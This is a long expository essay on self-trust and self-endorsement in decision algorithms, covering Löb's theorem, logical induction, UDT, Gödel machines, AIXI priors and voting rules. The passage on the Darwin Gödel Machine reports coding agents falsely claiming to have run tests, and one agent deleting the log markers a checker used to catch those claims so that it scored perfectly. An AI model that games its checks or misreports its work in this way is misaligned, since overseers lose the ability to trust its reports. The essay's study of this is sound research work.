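Two constructions in Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's draft are more ambitious. Each gives an infinite series of agents in which every agent can justify switching on the next, and the agents' deductive power never falls below a fixed level. In one of them, roughly, the theory Tₙ consists of arithmetic and the principle that, if the number n doesn't encode a proof of a contradiction in set theory, then whatever Tₙ₊₁ proves is true. An agent can check whether any particular n encodes such a proof. If set theory is consistent,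 no number does, so each agent can accept the next theory.

The construction avoids Löb's theorem because no agent can prove that all the checks will succeed. The theories even prove that one of the checks will fail, which is false if set theory is consistent. This false theorem does only limited damage. If one of the theories proves that the field will never flood, and the farm behaves like a computation, then the field will never flood, because arithmetic could confirm a flood and the theory would then contradict itself. But if the theory proves that something will happen eventually, that thing may never happen.

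The other construction introduces a number, κ, without giving it a value. The machine has to prove only that the field will stay dry for the next κ steps, and its successor has to prove the same for κ − 1 steps. The argument is the same for every positive κ, so all the generations can use a single theory. However, the guarantee covers only some unspecified finite time, and the farmer presumably wanted one that lasted indefinitely.

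*Vingean Reflection* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2015) discusses a puzzle that shows why an agent shouldn't trust its successors completely. Suppose the sluice machine also has to drain a pond once, on any day it likes. Every morning it considers leaving the job to tomorrow's controller. If it trusts that controller completely, it can reason that the controller will either drain the pond or make sure that a later one does. It concludes that the pond will be drained, so it does nothing today. Every later controller reasons the same way, and none of them ever drains the pond. Löb's theorem is inconvenient, but it also prevents this mistake.

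*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* proposes a different solution, in which agents reason about whether a statement is assertible (roughly, whether they have adequate grounds for it) instead of whether it is true. Whoever installs such an agent must still judge, outside the formal system, whether assertibility is a good enough standard for an action such as flooding a neighbour's field.

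### Trusting a successor without proof

People rarely demand proof before trusting someone, so it seems reasonable to let agents trust their successors to a degree. Demski and colleagues credit Stuart Armstrong with observing in 2013 that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for agents that reason with probabilities. An agent that is merely very confident in its later conclusions doesn't have to assert the principle that leads to a contradiction.

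The best-developed theory of this kind is logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues published in 2016. It gives probabilities to mathematical statements before anybody has proved or refuted them. One can think of each probability as the price of a bet on that statement in a market. Logical induction requires only that no trader with a reasonably simple and quick strategy can make unlimited profits while risking a limited amount. The usual requirement, that no bookmaker can make a certain profit from the agent, is too strict for an agent that hasn't finished calculating, because a bookmaker with a faster computer could always win.

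An agent that meets this requirement comes to trust its later probabilities. For example, if it supposes that another month of calculation will leave it more than 90 per cent sure that Lipman's 500-digit number is prime, then under that supposition it should already be at least about 90 per cent sure. But the guarantee applies to long series of such questions and holds only in the limit, so it does not establish when an agent will become trustworthy about any particular number.

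Demski and colleagues point out another problem. A logical inductor's early beliefs can be almost anything, because it has done little computation by then. UDT judges policies from the prior, so combining it with logical induction means obeying commitments the agent made when it had barely begun to reason.

Demski and colleagues illustrate what they want instead with a version of counterfactual mugging in which the coin has an unknown bias and the agent first sees some practice tosses. The agent loses 10 dollars if it pays on heads, and on tails it gets 100 dollars if it would have paid on heads. If the predictor considers what the agent would have done after those same practice tosses, UDT uses them and pays only if the probability of heads is below 10/11. If the predictor averages over everything the agent might have seen, UDT ignores the practice tosses and pays. So UDT already uses new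 information except where there is a reason not to. They want it to treat the results of its own thinking in the same way, but have only conjectures about how to do this.

They do prove some theorems about self-trust for agents that maximise expected utility. One makes precise the previous section's argument that a UDT agent which chooses its whole policy at once has no reason to rewrite itself, as long as its results depend only on how it behaves. Demski and colleagues find this theorem unsatisfying because a single calculation fixes all the agent's choices in advance, so there is no later decision to trust.

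Dai's original version of UDT, from 2009, chose each response separately. It is a more realistic model, but it can have trouble coordinating with itself. Suppose the agent must press a red or a green button twice, and somebody erases its memory of the first choice and tells it which attempt it is on. It gets 10 dollars for pressing green both times, 5 dollars for pressing red both times, and nothing for one of each. If it thinks its other choice is green with probability q, then pressing green is worth 10q dollars and pressing red is worth 5(1 − q). It therefore presses red if q is less than one third, even though two greens would pay twice as much as two reds, so it has a good reason to rewrite itself.

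The main theorem in *Understanding Trust* assumes that such coordination problems don't arise, that each act of self-modification changes only one later response, and that the agent knows its later self will use the same decision rule. Rewriting itself would force the agent to give a particular response later. No forced response can be better than the best one available, and the agent expects its later self to choose that one anyway, so it gains nothing by rewriting itself. It reaches this conclusion without knowing what the later choice will be, which the sluice machine could not do.

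The weak point is the agent's expectation about its later self. The agent must know that its later self will try to choose well, and must also value that future choice at least as highly as the best option it can identify now. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is, and they admit that it comes close to violating the principle they were trying to respect.

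*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, a note on the theorem, examines what happens if the agent's estimate can be wrong. Any error in the estimate carries over in full to the conclusion. If the agent might undervalue its later choice by up to 3 units, for example, the theorem shows only that no self-modification will look better by more than 3 units. Real self-trust requires the error to shrink to zero as the agent learns, for all possible modifications together, and the theorem does not guarantee this.

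These results make progress on the problem Löb's theorem raised, and they come closer than anything in the 2009 exchange to describing an algorithm that chooses itself for a reason. But they all take the agent's prior and utility function as inputs. A sluice controller whose utility function rewarded wet fields, or whose prior gave storms zero probability, could satisfy the assumptions as easily as a good controller.

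### Gödel machines

In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber designed the Gödel machine, a program meant to rewrite itself only when it can prove that doing so is an improvement. It starts with axioms describing its hardware, its surroundings, its utility function and its initial code. One part of the program deals with the outside world while another searches for proofs. If the search finds a proof that switching to some new code now has a higher expected utility than continuing to search, the machine switches.

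The machine might find an even better rewrite if it kept searching, so a proof that it should switch now takes account of all the rewrites it might otherwise have found later. Schmidhuber concluded that every rewrite the machine makes is globally optimal, given its axioms and utility function. The machine can also rewrite the part that searches for proofs, so in principle no fixed method determines how it should change. This is close to Yudkowsky's idea of a chooser that selects among algorithms, including itself.

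The Gödel machine has two serious difficulties. First, it might run for a very long time without changing anything, because hardly any useful change to a complicated program can be proved to help in an uncertain world. Second, if the new code will also act on proofs, then proving its value in general seems to require showing that those later proofs can be relied on, which raises the problem of Löb's theorem again. A Gödel machine may therefore keep its original code because it found no proof that a change would help, rather than because it showed that the code was best.

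The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang, Shengran Hu and colleagues introduced in 2025, drops the requirement of proof. It consists of coding agents, which are programs built around a fixed language model. The system picks an agent from an archive and shows it records of tasks it failed, and the agent proposes a change to its own code. The system then tests the new version on programming problems and adds it to the archive if it still works as a coding agent. The archive keeps weaker agents too, since some of the best later versions descend from mediocre ones.

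After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 per cent of the team's selection of problems from SWE-bench, a collection of real software faults. The first agent had solved 20 per cent. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The agents had, for example, given themselves better tools for editing files and learned to make several attempts at a problem and compare them. No Gödel machine of the original kind has achieved comparable results.

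| | Gödel machine (2003) | Darwin Gödel Machine (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| When it accepts a change | After proving that the change raises expected utility | After testing the new version |
| What people supply | Axioms and a utility function | Test problems, a language model and the rules for selecting agents |
| What it may rewrite | Any of its code, including the proof search | The agents' code, but not the language model or the selection rules |
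| Main weakness | It may never find a useful proof | A higher score may not mean a better agent |

Testing successors avoids the obstacle posed by Löb's theorem, because the system doesn't need to prove anything about them. But the choice of successor then depends entirely on the score, and designing any score involves choices of its own. The Darwin Gödel Machine also doesn't choose itself in Yudkowsky's sense, since the agents can't alter the procedure that selects among them.

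Some of the agents repeatedly reported that they had run tests on their code when they hadn't. The researchers set the system to reduce these false reports, which they measured with a check that looked for special markers in the agents' logs. One agent removed the markers, so the check could no longer detect the false reports. It got a perfect score, which made it the best available successor by the system's own measure. The researchers found this out by reading what the agent had changed.

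## Why self-endorsement does not single out one algorithm

Suppose somebody solved every technical problem of self-trust, so that a decision algorithm could compare all its possible successors and choose itself for good reasons of its own. Dai's first reply to Yudkowsky would still apply, because a great many other algorithms could do the same. An algorithm endorses itself if no alternative is better by its own standard. Written out, Dai's argument is:

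- D1. Many different algorithms endorse themselves.
- D2. They disagree about what to do, in ways that people care about.
- D3. Each of them passes the test completely, so the test can't rank them.
- D4. No other formal condition gives people a good reason to prefer one of them.

It follows that people have to choose with their own unformalised judgement. Dai didn't state D4, but his argument needs it. If D4 meant only that no formal condition picks out a single algorithm, it would be too easy to refute. "The shortest self-endorsing program in Python, or the alphabetically first if several tie" presumably picks one out, but nobody has any reason to run it. A useful condition has to narrow the field and also come with a reason to trust whatever is left.

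### Two agents that each prefer themselves

The theorem that expected utility theory recommends itself holds for every prior. Each prior therefore gives a separate self-endorsing algorithm, which supports D1.

In the earlier example, a ticket at an unknown price pays 1 if some event happens. A doubtful agent that gives the event a probability of 0.3 buys at any price below 0.3, while a confident agent that gives it 0.9 buys at any price below 0.9.

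| | Doubtful agent's policy | Confident agent's policy |
|---|---|---|
| Expected gain if the probability is 0.3 | 0.045 | −0.135 |
| Expected gain if the probability is 0.9 | 0.225 | 0.405 |
| Average gain if the event happens | 0.255 | 0.495 |
| Average gain if it doesn't | −0.045 | −0.405 |

Each agent expects that it would do 0.18 worse with the other's policy. They act differently at 60 per cent of the possible prices. At a price of 0.6, the doubtful agent expects to lose 0.3 by buying and the confident agent expects to gain 0.3. A third person could rank the policies before the outcome is known only by using a probability of their own. They would rank the confident agent's policy higher if that probability were above 0.6 and lower if it were below.

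Pettigrew found the same result across his wider range of problems, so it isn't due to the simple bet. For each probability he tried, from 0.1 to 0.9, an agent with that probability expected to do best by using it.

The same is true of utility functions. The proof of the theorem uses one utility function to value both the options and the theories, but it doesn't matter which. If a different function V replaces U throughout, maximising expected V is the best policy by V's standard. The farmer who waits for the crop to ripen thinks that harvesting today would be worse by 13 units, while the farmer in debt, who has the same beliefs about the weather, thinks that waiting would be worse by 2. This is also why the rule of minimising expected utility had to pass, since minimising expected U is the same as maximising expected −U.

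So D1 and D2 are secure, and D3 follows from how the test works. That leaves D4.

### Preferring simpler worlds

An obvious way to narrow the field is to require a prior that favours simple explanations. The Solomonoff prior is the standard attempt to make this exact. It starts with a universal Turing machine, called the reference machine, and imagines feeding it random bits as a program. The probability of a string of data x is

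M(x) = Σ 2^(−|p|),

where the sum is over the programs p whose output begins with x, leaving out those that merely add unused bits to a shorter one, and |p| is the length of p in bits. A 10-bit program contributes about one part in a thousand and a 20-bit program about one part in a million. Patterns with short programs therefore get most of the probability.

But the length of a program depends on the machine that runs it. Suppose that on one machine an alternating pattern takes 10 bits and a steady pattern takes 20, so the alternating one gets about a thousand times as much weight. A second machine might have a built-in instruction for the steady pattern, so that the steady pattern takes 5 bits and the alternating one takes 15. The steady pattern then gets about a thousand times as much weight, even though both machines can compute the same things.

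For prediction, the choice of machine matters less than this suggests. If a 100-bit translator lets machine A run machine B's programs, no pattern's shortest program is more than 100 bits longer on A than on B. Changing machines therefore raises the limit on a predictor's mistakes by only a fixed amount, which matters little over a billion predictions but can matter much more over fifty.

Agents that act have no such guarantee. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter proved that a bad choice of machine can cause very poor performance in AIXI, the idealised agent that maximises expected reward under a prior of this kind. They constructed two bad priors.

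Their "indifference prior" works on an agent with a fixed lifetime. The machine that defines the prior uses the first bits of each program to scramble the agent's actions before they reach the simulated world, as if somebody tossed a coin after every button press to decide whether to reverse it. The agent's choices then have no effect on what it should expect, so every policy is equally good. The machine is contrived, and the trick stops working if the agent's lifetime gets longer.

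The "dogmatic prior" is more worrying. It can be built for any policy that a program could follow, such as always doing nothing. The prior gives most of its weight to a world that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy, but gives zero reward for ever once the agent departs from it. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. If that world has 100 times the weight of the normal mixture of worlds, its share is about 99 per cent. The expected reward from departing from the policy is then at most about 0.0099, so the agent will do nothing for as long as it expects a reward of more than 0.01 from doing nothing.

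Experience will never correct this agent. The punishing world and the normal mixture predict exactly the same observations as long as the agent follows the policy, so the 99 per cent never changes. In one of Leike and Hutter's examples, AIXI has to predict a series of bits and dogmatically follows a policy that gets every third bit right, which is worse than guessing at random.

They also proved that, for any computable policy, some universal prior makes AIXI perform almost exactly as that policy would in every environment. Each of these versions of AIXI maximises expected reward, favours short programs on some machine and ranks its own policy highest. The three requirements therefore exclude hardly any behaviour that a program could produce, which is probably the strongest mathematical support for Dai's side of the argument. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Leike's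 later thesis, adds a "Gödel prior" that stops a computable version of AIXI from acting at all.

Rejecting dogmatic machines as unnatural, as Leike and Hutter describe theirs, requires a definition of "natural". They considered requiring short translators in both directions between the chosen machine and a standard one, but the standard machine must then be chosen too. The requirement may also exclude little, since the dogmatic machine in the example above needs only about 7 extra bits to run the standard machine's programs, and the translator in the other direction is longer mainly by the length of the policy. In 2010 Markus Müller tried to find natural machines by working out how often each would appear in a random sequence of machines simulating one another, with short translators more likely. The frequencies never stabilise, so the process doesn't select any machines.

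More neutral standards of performance don't single out one algorithm either. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in one. Leike and Hutter proved that every policy is Pareto optimal across the computable environments. This is because wherever two policies first differ, some environment rewards one policy's action forever and punishes the other's, and another environment does the reverse.

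Designers can instead force the agent to explore. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) recommends adding Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its probability and acts for a while as if it were true. Another method, BayesExp, brings an agent's average performance close to the best still achievable from its current situation, whatever the reference machine. But the agent may fall into an inescapable trap first, and BayesExp makes it take actions that it considers very likely to be disastrous. A dogmatic agent would therefore remove the exploring component if it could. Designers who force it to explore would be overruling its self-assessment because they think its prior is wrong.

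### When evidence brings priors together

Many differences between priors disappear with experience. The neighbour who began with a storm probability of 0.05 still waited after the barometer fell. If seabirds then fly inland, and that is independent evidence of the same strength, the neighbour's probability rises to about 0.46. Waiting is then worth about 58.9, so the neighbour harvests, as the original farmer did after one sign.

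In 1962 the mathematicians David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved that if two people agree about which events have probability zero, and both update by Bayes's rule on the same growing evidence, each should be certain that their forecasts will eventually merge. The theorem sets no limit on how long this takes, and they may have to choose before their forecasts merge.

The same evidence can move two observers' predictions in opposite directions. Yudkowsky gives an example in his 2008 essay *Where Recursive Justification Hits Bottom*. Two observers each give the first ball from an urn a one-half chance of being red. Somebody then draws nine balls without replacing them, and three are red and six are white. One observer thinks the urn-maker picked the proportion of red balls at random, and now gives the next ball a 4/11 chance of being red. The other thinks the urn started with ten red balls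 and ten white ones, so seven of the eleven remaining balls would be red and the chance is 7/11. If each gives some probability to the other's account of the urn, further draws will usually help them find out who was right.

Convergence can fail even when no agent assigns zero probability to anything relevant. The dogmatic agent, for example, never tries the policies it is wrong about. However, even a badly biased agent eventually acts well if it becomes more and more patient and can always get back to any situation, whatever it has done. This exception does not cover a farmer who can permanently lose the farm.

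Convergence also fails if one of the agents starts by giving a hypothesis zero probability, as in Dai's example of the Solomonoff prior and an uncomputable universe. Suppose people find a device that reports whether any given program will ever stop. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this for every case. If the device answered thousands of hard questions, and every answer people could check was right, they would start to suspect that it was always right. An agent with the Solomonoff prior would never give that hypothesis any probability, and would explain each new batch of answers with some longer program.

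An agent that cares only about its own future observations might lose very little by this, since for any finite series of observations, some program can reproduce it. This may be why the assumption once seemed harmless. It matters more if the agent's utility function is about the world itself, because the agent will choose as if such universes could not exist. Its designers could add programs that consult a device of this kind, but no program in the enlarged set could answer the same question about all the others, so a device that could would still have probability zero. Somebody has to decide how many times to enlarge the set, and self-endorsement cannot settle this because an agent with any of the resulting priors will endorse itself.

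Evidence is even less help with utility functions. The two farmers could agree about every fact and still want different things.

### A test that seemed to leave one method

Self-endorsement briefly seemed as though it might single out one method of learning from evidence. In *Immodest Inductive Methods* (1971), Lewis called a method immodest if, by its own estimate, no rival is more accurate. He thought immodesty was necessary for stable trust, because anyone who trusted a method that rated another as more accurate should switch to the other. He didn't think it was sufficient, and illustrated this by repeating a story about a fortune-teller who looks into her crystal ball to check whether it is reliable and sees the answer "Yes".

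Lewis applied the test to a family of methods that the philosopher Rudolf Carnap had studied. Suppose there are k kinds of thing, and that a sample of s things contains sᵢ of kind i. The probability that the next thing is of kind i is

(sᵢ + λ/k) / (s + λ).

In effect, the method adds λ imaginary observations to the real ones, divided equally among the kinds. The larger λ is, the more slowly the method learns. With two colours and λ = 2, the formula gives a probability of 4/11 that the next ball from Yudkowsky's urn is red. After a single white ball, the probability that the next is also white is 2/3 if λ = 2, about 0.52 if λ = 20, and 1 if λ = 0.

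Using one of Carnap's measures of accuracy, based on squared errors, Lewis derived an equation for the values of λ that recommend themselves. The equation always had exactly one solution, so a purely formal test had apparently reduced an infinite family of methods to one.

The solution is λ = 0 whenever the sample is empty or all of one kind. Someone who had seen one white ball would then have to be certain that the next was white. Lewis rejected this result as clearly unreasonable. He kept the requirement of immodesty and suggested changing the measure of accuracy or looking beyond Carnap's family of inductive methods. He was using his judgement about a particular case to correct the formal test.

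Spielman (1972), in *Lewis on Immodest Inductive Models*, argued that the result came from a conceptual error. Lewis explains the proposed correction in *Spielman and Lewis on Inductive Immodesty* (1974), which is that a method estimating its own accuracy should ignore how it would perform in circumstances that the evidence has already ruled out. With this change, every value of λ recommends itself on any evidence, so the test no longer singles out one method. Spielman concluded that the test was of no value for choosing between methods.

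People who score forecasters want self-endorsement. *Theory and Applications of Proper Scoring Rules* (2014) defines a strictly proper scoring rule as one under which forecasters always expect the lowest penalty from stating the probabilities they believe. Such a rule rewards honesty because it makes every possible set of probabilities look best to whoever holds it. For the same reason, a forecaster's expected score does not show whether the forecaster's beliefs are any good.

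### Voting rules that choose themselves

Self-endorsement is not always easy to achieve. A similar requirement in voting theory, self-selectivity, eliminates almost all voting rules. Suppose a group must choose a voting rule as well as an option, and each member ranks the available rules by how much they like the option each rule would select. A rule is self-selective if it selects itself when applied to these rankings.

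Koray and Slinko give an example in which a familiar rule fails. Three voters rank five options:

| Rank | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | a | e |
| 2 | b | b | b |
| 3 | c | c | c |
| 4 | d | d | d |
| 5 | e | e | a |

Koray and Slinko's *Self-Selective Social Choice Functions* gives an example in which the Borda count does not select itself. Three voters rank the options, and an option gets four points for each first place, three for each second place and so on. Option b wins with 9 points, against 8 for a. The only rival rule is to let voter 1 decide, which selects a. Voters 1 and 2 prefer a to b, so they prefer the rival rule, while voter 3 prefers the Borda count. Applied to the choice between these two rules, the Borda count therefore selects the dictatorship of voter 1.

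*Self‐Selective Social Choice Functions Verify Arrow and Gibbard‐Satterthwaite Theorems* (Koray, 2000) proves the general theorem. It covers rules that treat all options alike and select any option that everyone ranks first. If there can be three or more options, only dictatorships among these rules select themselves against every set of rival rules, whatever the voters want.

A dictatorship passes the test for much the same reason as expected utility theory, so this does not refute D1 for groups. The dictator's preferences decide both which option is best and which rule is best, so the two choices can't conflict. But with ten voters there are ten dictatorships, each of which selects itself, and they disagree about what to do. The theorem provides no reason to prefer one voter to another, so even the strictest version of the test does not solve Dai's problem.

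Koray and Slinko consider the test too strong, because a rule has to defeat rivals that no society would contemplate. They try excluding rivals that select an option when another would be better for somebody and worse for nobody. Dictatorships then pass the test, and so does a strange rule that sets aside all such options and selects whichever of the rest a particular voter likes least. Other restrictions on the rivals let other rules pass.

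How many rules pass the test also depends on what the voters expect. Gafni (2025), in *Centralization and Stability in Formal Constitutions*, studies groups that vote yes or no on each proposal, including proposals to replace the voting rule. Barberà and Jackson (2004) had found that, among rules that treat all voters alike and also govern their own replacement, only simple majority was stable. Gafni drops the condition that a rule must treat voters alike. If everyone expects the votes on each future proposal to be like independent coin tosses, and people with no preference may vote for change, only dictatorship is stable. But if a rule needs only some shared expectation under which voters would keep it, every reasonable rule passes. The test can thus single out majority rule or dictatorship, or allow nearly any rule, depending on conditions that somebody has to choose first.

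### Judging with the mind one has

A year before he answered Dai, Yudkowsky discussed a closely related problem in *Where Recursive Justification Hits Bottom*, which asks how anyone can justify expecting the future to resemble the past. He imagines minds who think that the more often something has happened, the less likely it is to happen again. Their prior has always failed, but by their own standard that is an excellent reason to expect it to succeed, so they keep it. So Yudkowsky accepted that consistent minds can disagree completely, and that no argument would persuade all of them.

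He answers that people have to examine their principles with the minds they already have. Even if they decided to trust something else, such as a computer program, the decision would be theirs. Their reasons will eventually become circular, which he finds acceptable as long as they keep every part of the circle open to question. He contrasts this with a sheet of paper on which someone has written that everything on the sheet is true and that a helium atom has a mass of 20 grams. The paper supports itself, but nothing explains how it could have come to be right. People can partly explain why their brains work, because natural selection would have quickly eliminated creatures that learned backwards.

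This is a good reply to a sceptic. The doubtful agent has no reason to give up its probability of 0.3 merely because an agent with a different prior would endorse 0.9. Likewise, people can rely on experience without first convincing backward learners.

Dai still thought people could recognise some self-endorsing algorithms as mistaken, and claimed that they would have to use human wisdom to do it. Yudkowsky's essay supports this claim, since the mind he tells people to use is a human one, which nobody has written as a program. He also writes, "The point is not to be reflectively consistent. The point is to win." This fits his later condition that the algorithm must first solve the decision problem, but it gives little support to treating self-reproduction as evidence that the algorithm has solved it.

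The appeal to evolution is also weaker for Dai's examples than for learning backwards. A prior that made our ancestors expect food to poison them because it had never done so before would have killed them, but being wrong about whether the universe is computable would not have.

The advice becomes much less useful once an engineer hands decisions over to an algorithm. The engineer can follow the essay, question everything and install the program that seems best, but from then on the program does the examining. If its prior is dogmatic, it will always conclude that it should carry on, however thoroughly it examines itself. Yudkowsky describes religious people who lose their faith after noticing that their prayers go unanswered. They can do this because they have ways of judging a belief that don't come from the belief itself. An agent that judges everything by one fixed prior has no independent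 way to judge that prior.

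## Whether unsolved dilemmas show that the foundations are incomplete

Yudkowsky also suggested a test that doesn't depend on how an algorithm rates itself. If any dilemmas remain, he said, the theorist hasn't hit bottom and should step back and compact further. A dogmatic agent can go on endorsing itself for ever, but it can't stop other people from finding a problem that it handles badly. The reasoning behind the test seems to be:

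- F1. Complete foundations settle every well-posed decision problem.
- F2. This algorithm leaves a well-posed decision problem unsettled.
- F3. So its foundations are incomplete.

The foundations include the decision theory, the prior, the utility function and whatever definitions the algorithm needs to apply them. The argument is valid, but an algorithm can leave a problem unsettled in at least four ways: it may never reach a stable verdict, it may find several solutions and no reason to pick one, it may reach a verdict that its supporters reject, or its verdict may depend on a notion that nobody has defined.

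### A choice that undermines itself

In 1978 Gibbard and Harper turned an old story into a decision problem. A man in Damascus learns that Death is coming for him tomorrow. Death has already chosen a city to wait in, based on a forecast of the man's location that is right 99 per cent of the time. The man can stay or ride to Aleppo. Suppose surviving is worth 100 to him and riding to Aleppo subtracts 10.

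| | Death waits in Damascus | Death waits in Aleppo |
|---|---|---|
| Stay | 0 | 100 |
| Ride to Aleppo | 90 | −10 |

If the man follows CDT and expects to stay, he thinks Death is almost certainly in Damascus. Staying is then worth 1 and riding is worth 89, so he decides to ride. But now he thinks Death is almost certainly in Aleppo, which makes staying worth 99 and riding worth −9. The two acts are equally good only if he thinks the probability that Death is in Aleppo is 0.45, and he can believe that only while he is undecided. Once he decides on either act, the other looks much better.

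Under EDT, staying is worth 1 and riding is worth −9, so he should stay and at least save himself the journey. UDT gives the same answer, because Death's forecast depends on his policy. The dilemma is therefore unsolved for CDT but not for its main rivals.

Gaifman (1999), in *Self-reference and the acyclicity of rational choice*, describes a puzzle that is harder to escape by changing theories. Adam can take one box containing 10 dollars, or two such boxes. Mr Z, who is trustworthy, promises him another 100 dollars if he acts irrationally, which means choosing an option while believing that another would bring him more. Taking one box looks irrational, so Adam considers doing that for the bonus. But if he expects 110 dollars from taking one box, the choice is rational and he gets no bonus. The same happens if he tries to earn the bonus by taking both.

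Adam may conclude that he can't get the bonus and take both boxes for 20 dollars. That now seems the only rational choice, so taking one box would be irrational and would earn the bonus after all, which puts him back where he started. Gaifman concludes that Adam has to leave the promise out of his deliberations. The promise still has meaning, since somebody who took one box on a whim would receive 110 dollars, but a person trying to choose rationally can't use it.

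Gaifman proposes a general rule against reasoning in such circles. He says it supports Isaac Levi's and Wolfgang Spohn's restrictions on predicting one's own choices while making them. The man in Damascus could follow a rule like this by refusing to treat his inclinations as evidence of where Death is. CDT would then give him a stable answer, but he would be ignoring his best evidence.

Adam's problem arguably isn't well posed, because nobody can fill in its table of values without first knowing which option is rational, whereas the table for Damascus is complete before anyone applies a theory to it. This distinction is reasonable, but people whose algorithm fails on a problem will be tempted to call the problem badly posed.

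Circular reasoning can also arise with an ordinary table. Suppose Cassandra, a prophet with an excellent record, warns someone against an act and predicts that they will ignore her. Following the warning would make that prediction false and give them less reason to trust the warning, while ignoring it would make the prediction true and give them more reason to trust it.

### Two ways to split six dollars

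Freaky Fairness, the scheme from the 2009 post, needed a rule for dividing the programs' winnings. Its inventor, Vladimir Slepnev, illustrated the difficulty with a game with the same properties as the one below. One player picks a row and the other picks a column, and the row player's payoff is listed first. The symbols ε₁ and ε₂ stand for very small amounts.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 4, 1 | 1, 3 |
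| Bottom | 2, 4 | 3 + ε₁, 2 + ε₂ |

The players can sign a contract and transfer money, so they should choose Bottom and Left, which earns them six dollars in total. They still have to decide how to divide it.

A standard answer is the Shapley value. With two people, each gets what they could have had alone, plus half of what the pair gains by cooperating. The American Mathematical Society's *The Shapley Value, or How to Split a Bill* applies the same idea to costs. If two friends would spend 20 and 25 dollars dining separately but 55 together, they share the extra 10 equally and pay 25 and 30.

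In Slepnev's game it isn't obvious what each player could have had alone. One measure is what players can guarantee themselves if they choose first and the other player then tries to hurt them. That is 2 for the row player and 2 + ε₂ for the column player, so the row player's share is

2 + (6 − 2 − 2 − ε₂)/2 = 3 − ε₂/2.

Another measure is what players can guarantee if they choose second, after seeing the other's move. That is 3 + ε₁ for the row player and 3 for the column player, and the row player's share becomes

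3 + ε₁ + (6 − 3 − ε₁ − 3)/2 = 3 + ε₁/2.

If ε₁ and ε₂ are both two cents, the row player gets 2.99 dollars on the first measure and 3.01 on the second. The gap can be larger. If the row player's payoff for Bottom and Right were 3.90 dollars and the column player's were exactly 2, the row player would get 3 dollars on one measure and 3.45 on the other.

The two measures agree if the players may randomise, but Slepnev wasn't happy with that answer either. The players never need the outcome Bottom and Right, because they could get the same payoffs on average by drawing lots among the other three outcomes. Yet small changes to the payoffs of Bottom and Right still determine who gets more.

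Copy-recognition can enforce the split from either measure, so it doesn't help the programmers choose between the measures. If they pick different ones, each program will treat the other as an enemy.

Freaky Fairness calculated what every group of players could guarantee itself. If all the programs were exact copies, they earned the largest total available and split it according to the Shapley value. Otherwise, the copies played to hold the remaining players' total down to what those players could guarantee themselves as a group. Slepnev offered a proof that no group could gain by abandoning the algorithm.

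In 2011 a LessWrong reader showed in *Freaky unfairness* that this was false. Suppose each of three players nominates someone, and anyone with at least two nominations wins $300. By symmetry, Freaky Fairness gives each player $100. A player who deviates alone gets nothing, because the other two can nominate one of themselves and share the prize. But if two players deviate together, they can take $150 each, and the third can't stop them.

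The proof had assumed that the Shapley value always gives each group at least what it could guarantee itself. Here every pair can guarantee itself 300 dollars, but no division of 300 dollars among three people gives every pair the full amount. The algorithm is still a Nash equilibrium, but not a strong one, which would have to withstand deviations by groups as well as by single players. In games like this no strong equilibrium exists, because under any division some group could do better by leaving. So programmers can't always avoid the question of fairness by looking for a split that no group would reject.

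In a later post, *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, Yudkowsky showed how programs could limit the damage from such disagreements. Suppose one agent thinks the fair payoffs are 12 each, the other thinks they are 11 for the first agent and 13 for itself, and both get 8 if they fail to agree. The first agent shouldn't accept 11 and 13, because others would then have an incentive to skew their ideas of fairness. It can safely accept 10 for itself and 11 for the other agent, because the other agent then gets less than the 12 that the first considers fair. Both still get more than 8, and neither gains from having a different idea of fairness.

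In the comments, Stuart Armstrong proposed giving each agent what the other considers its fair share, here 11 and 12. That is better for both, but each agent then has no stake in what the other receives and could hurt it without losing anything. Yudkowsky's proposal makes it less urgent to agree about fairness, but each agent must still start with some idea of fairness. He assumed a "magical" definition of a fair outcome and asked how to use it.

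### Paying for a mathematical fact

In ordinary counterfactual mugging, an agent following UDT pays 100 dollars on tails because it would have received 10,000 dollars on heads for having that policy. Suppose the predictor instead uses a logical coin, such as whether the trillionth digit of π is even. If the digit is odd, the predictor asks for 100 dollars. If the digit is even, it gives 10,000 dollars to any agent that would have paid had the digit been odd. The agent calculates the digit and finds it is odd.

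UDT weights each possible world by its prior probability, so its verdict depends on whether the agent chooses its policy before or after doing the calculation. Before the calculation, the agent might give even and odd a probability of one half each, which makes paying worth $4,950. Afterwards, it knows that the digit couldn't have been even, so paying is worth −$100.

Both verdicts are awkward for supporters of UDT. If the agent refuses to pay, it does the opposite of what it would have wanted to bind itself to do a minute before the calculation, and avoiding such conflicts was one of UDT's main attractions. If the agent pays, it has to judge its policies as if it hadn't yet worked out some of the mathematics, which is called logical updatelessness. It is hard to say how much mathematics the agent should ignore.

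For example, suppose the predictor asks for 100 dollars because 7 × 8 is 56, and says that it would have given the agent 10,000 dollars if 7 × 8 had been 54. An agent that began with 2 per cent credence that 7 × 8 is 54 would value the policy of paying at 0.02 × 10,000 − 0.98 × 100 = 102 dollars, so it should pay. Few people who would pay after a coin toss would pay here. They could choose a later starting point, at which the agent already knows its multiplication tables but not the digits of π. However, UDT doesn't specify which starting point to use.

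### A predictor that the agent can simulate

Another problem arises when Newcomb's predictor has a slower computer than the agent. In this version, called Agent Simulates Predictor, each knows the other's source code. The predictor can't run the agent's program to the end, so it has to reason about it in general terms. But the agent can run the predictor's program and learn exactly what it forecast.

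An agent that calculates the predictor's forecast before choosing may then treat it as a settled mathematical fact and take both boxes for the extra 1,000 dollars. The predictor can work out that the agent will reason this way, so it leaves the opaque box empty, and the agent gets 1,000 dollars. An agent whose computer was too slow to calculate the forecast would know only that the forecast would match its choice, so it would take one box and receive a million dollars.

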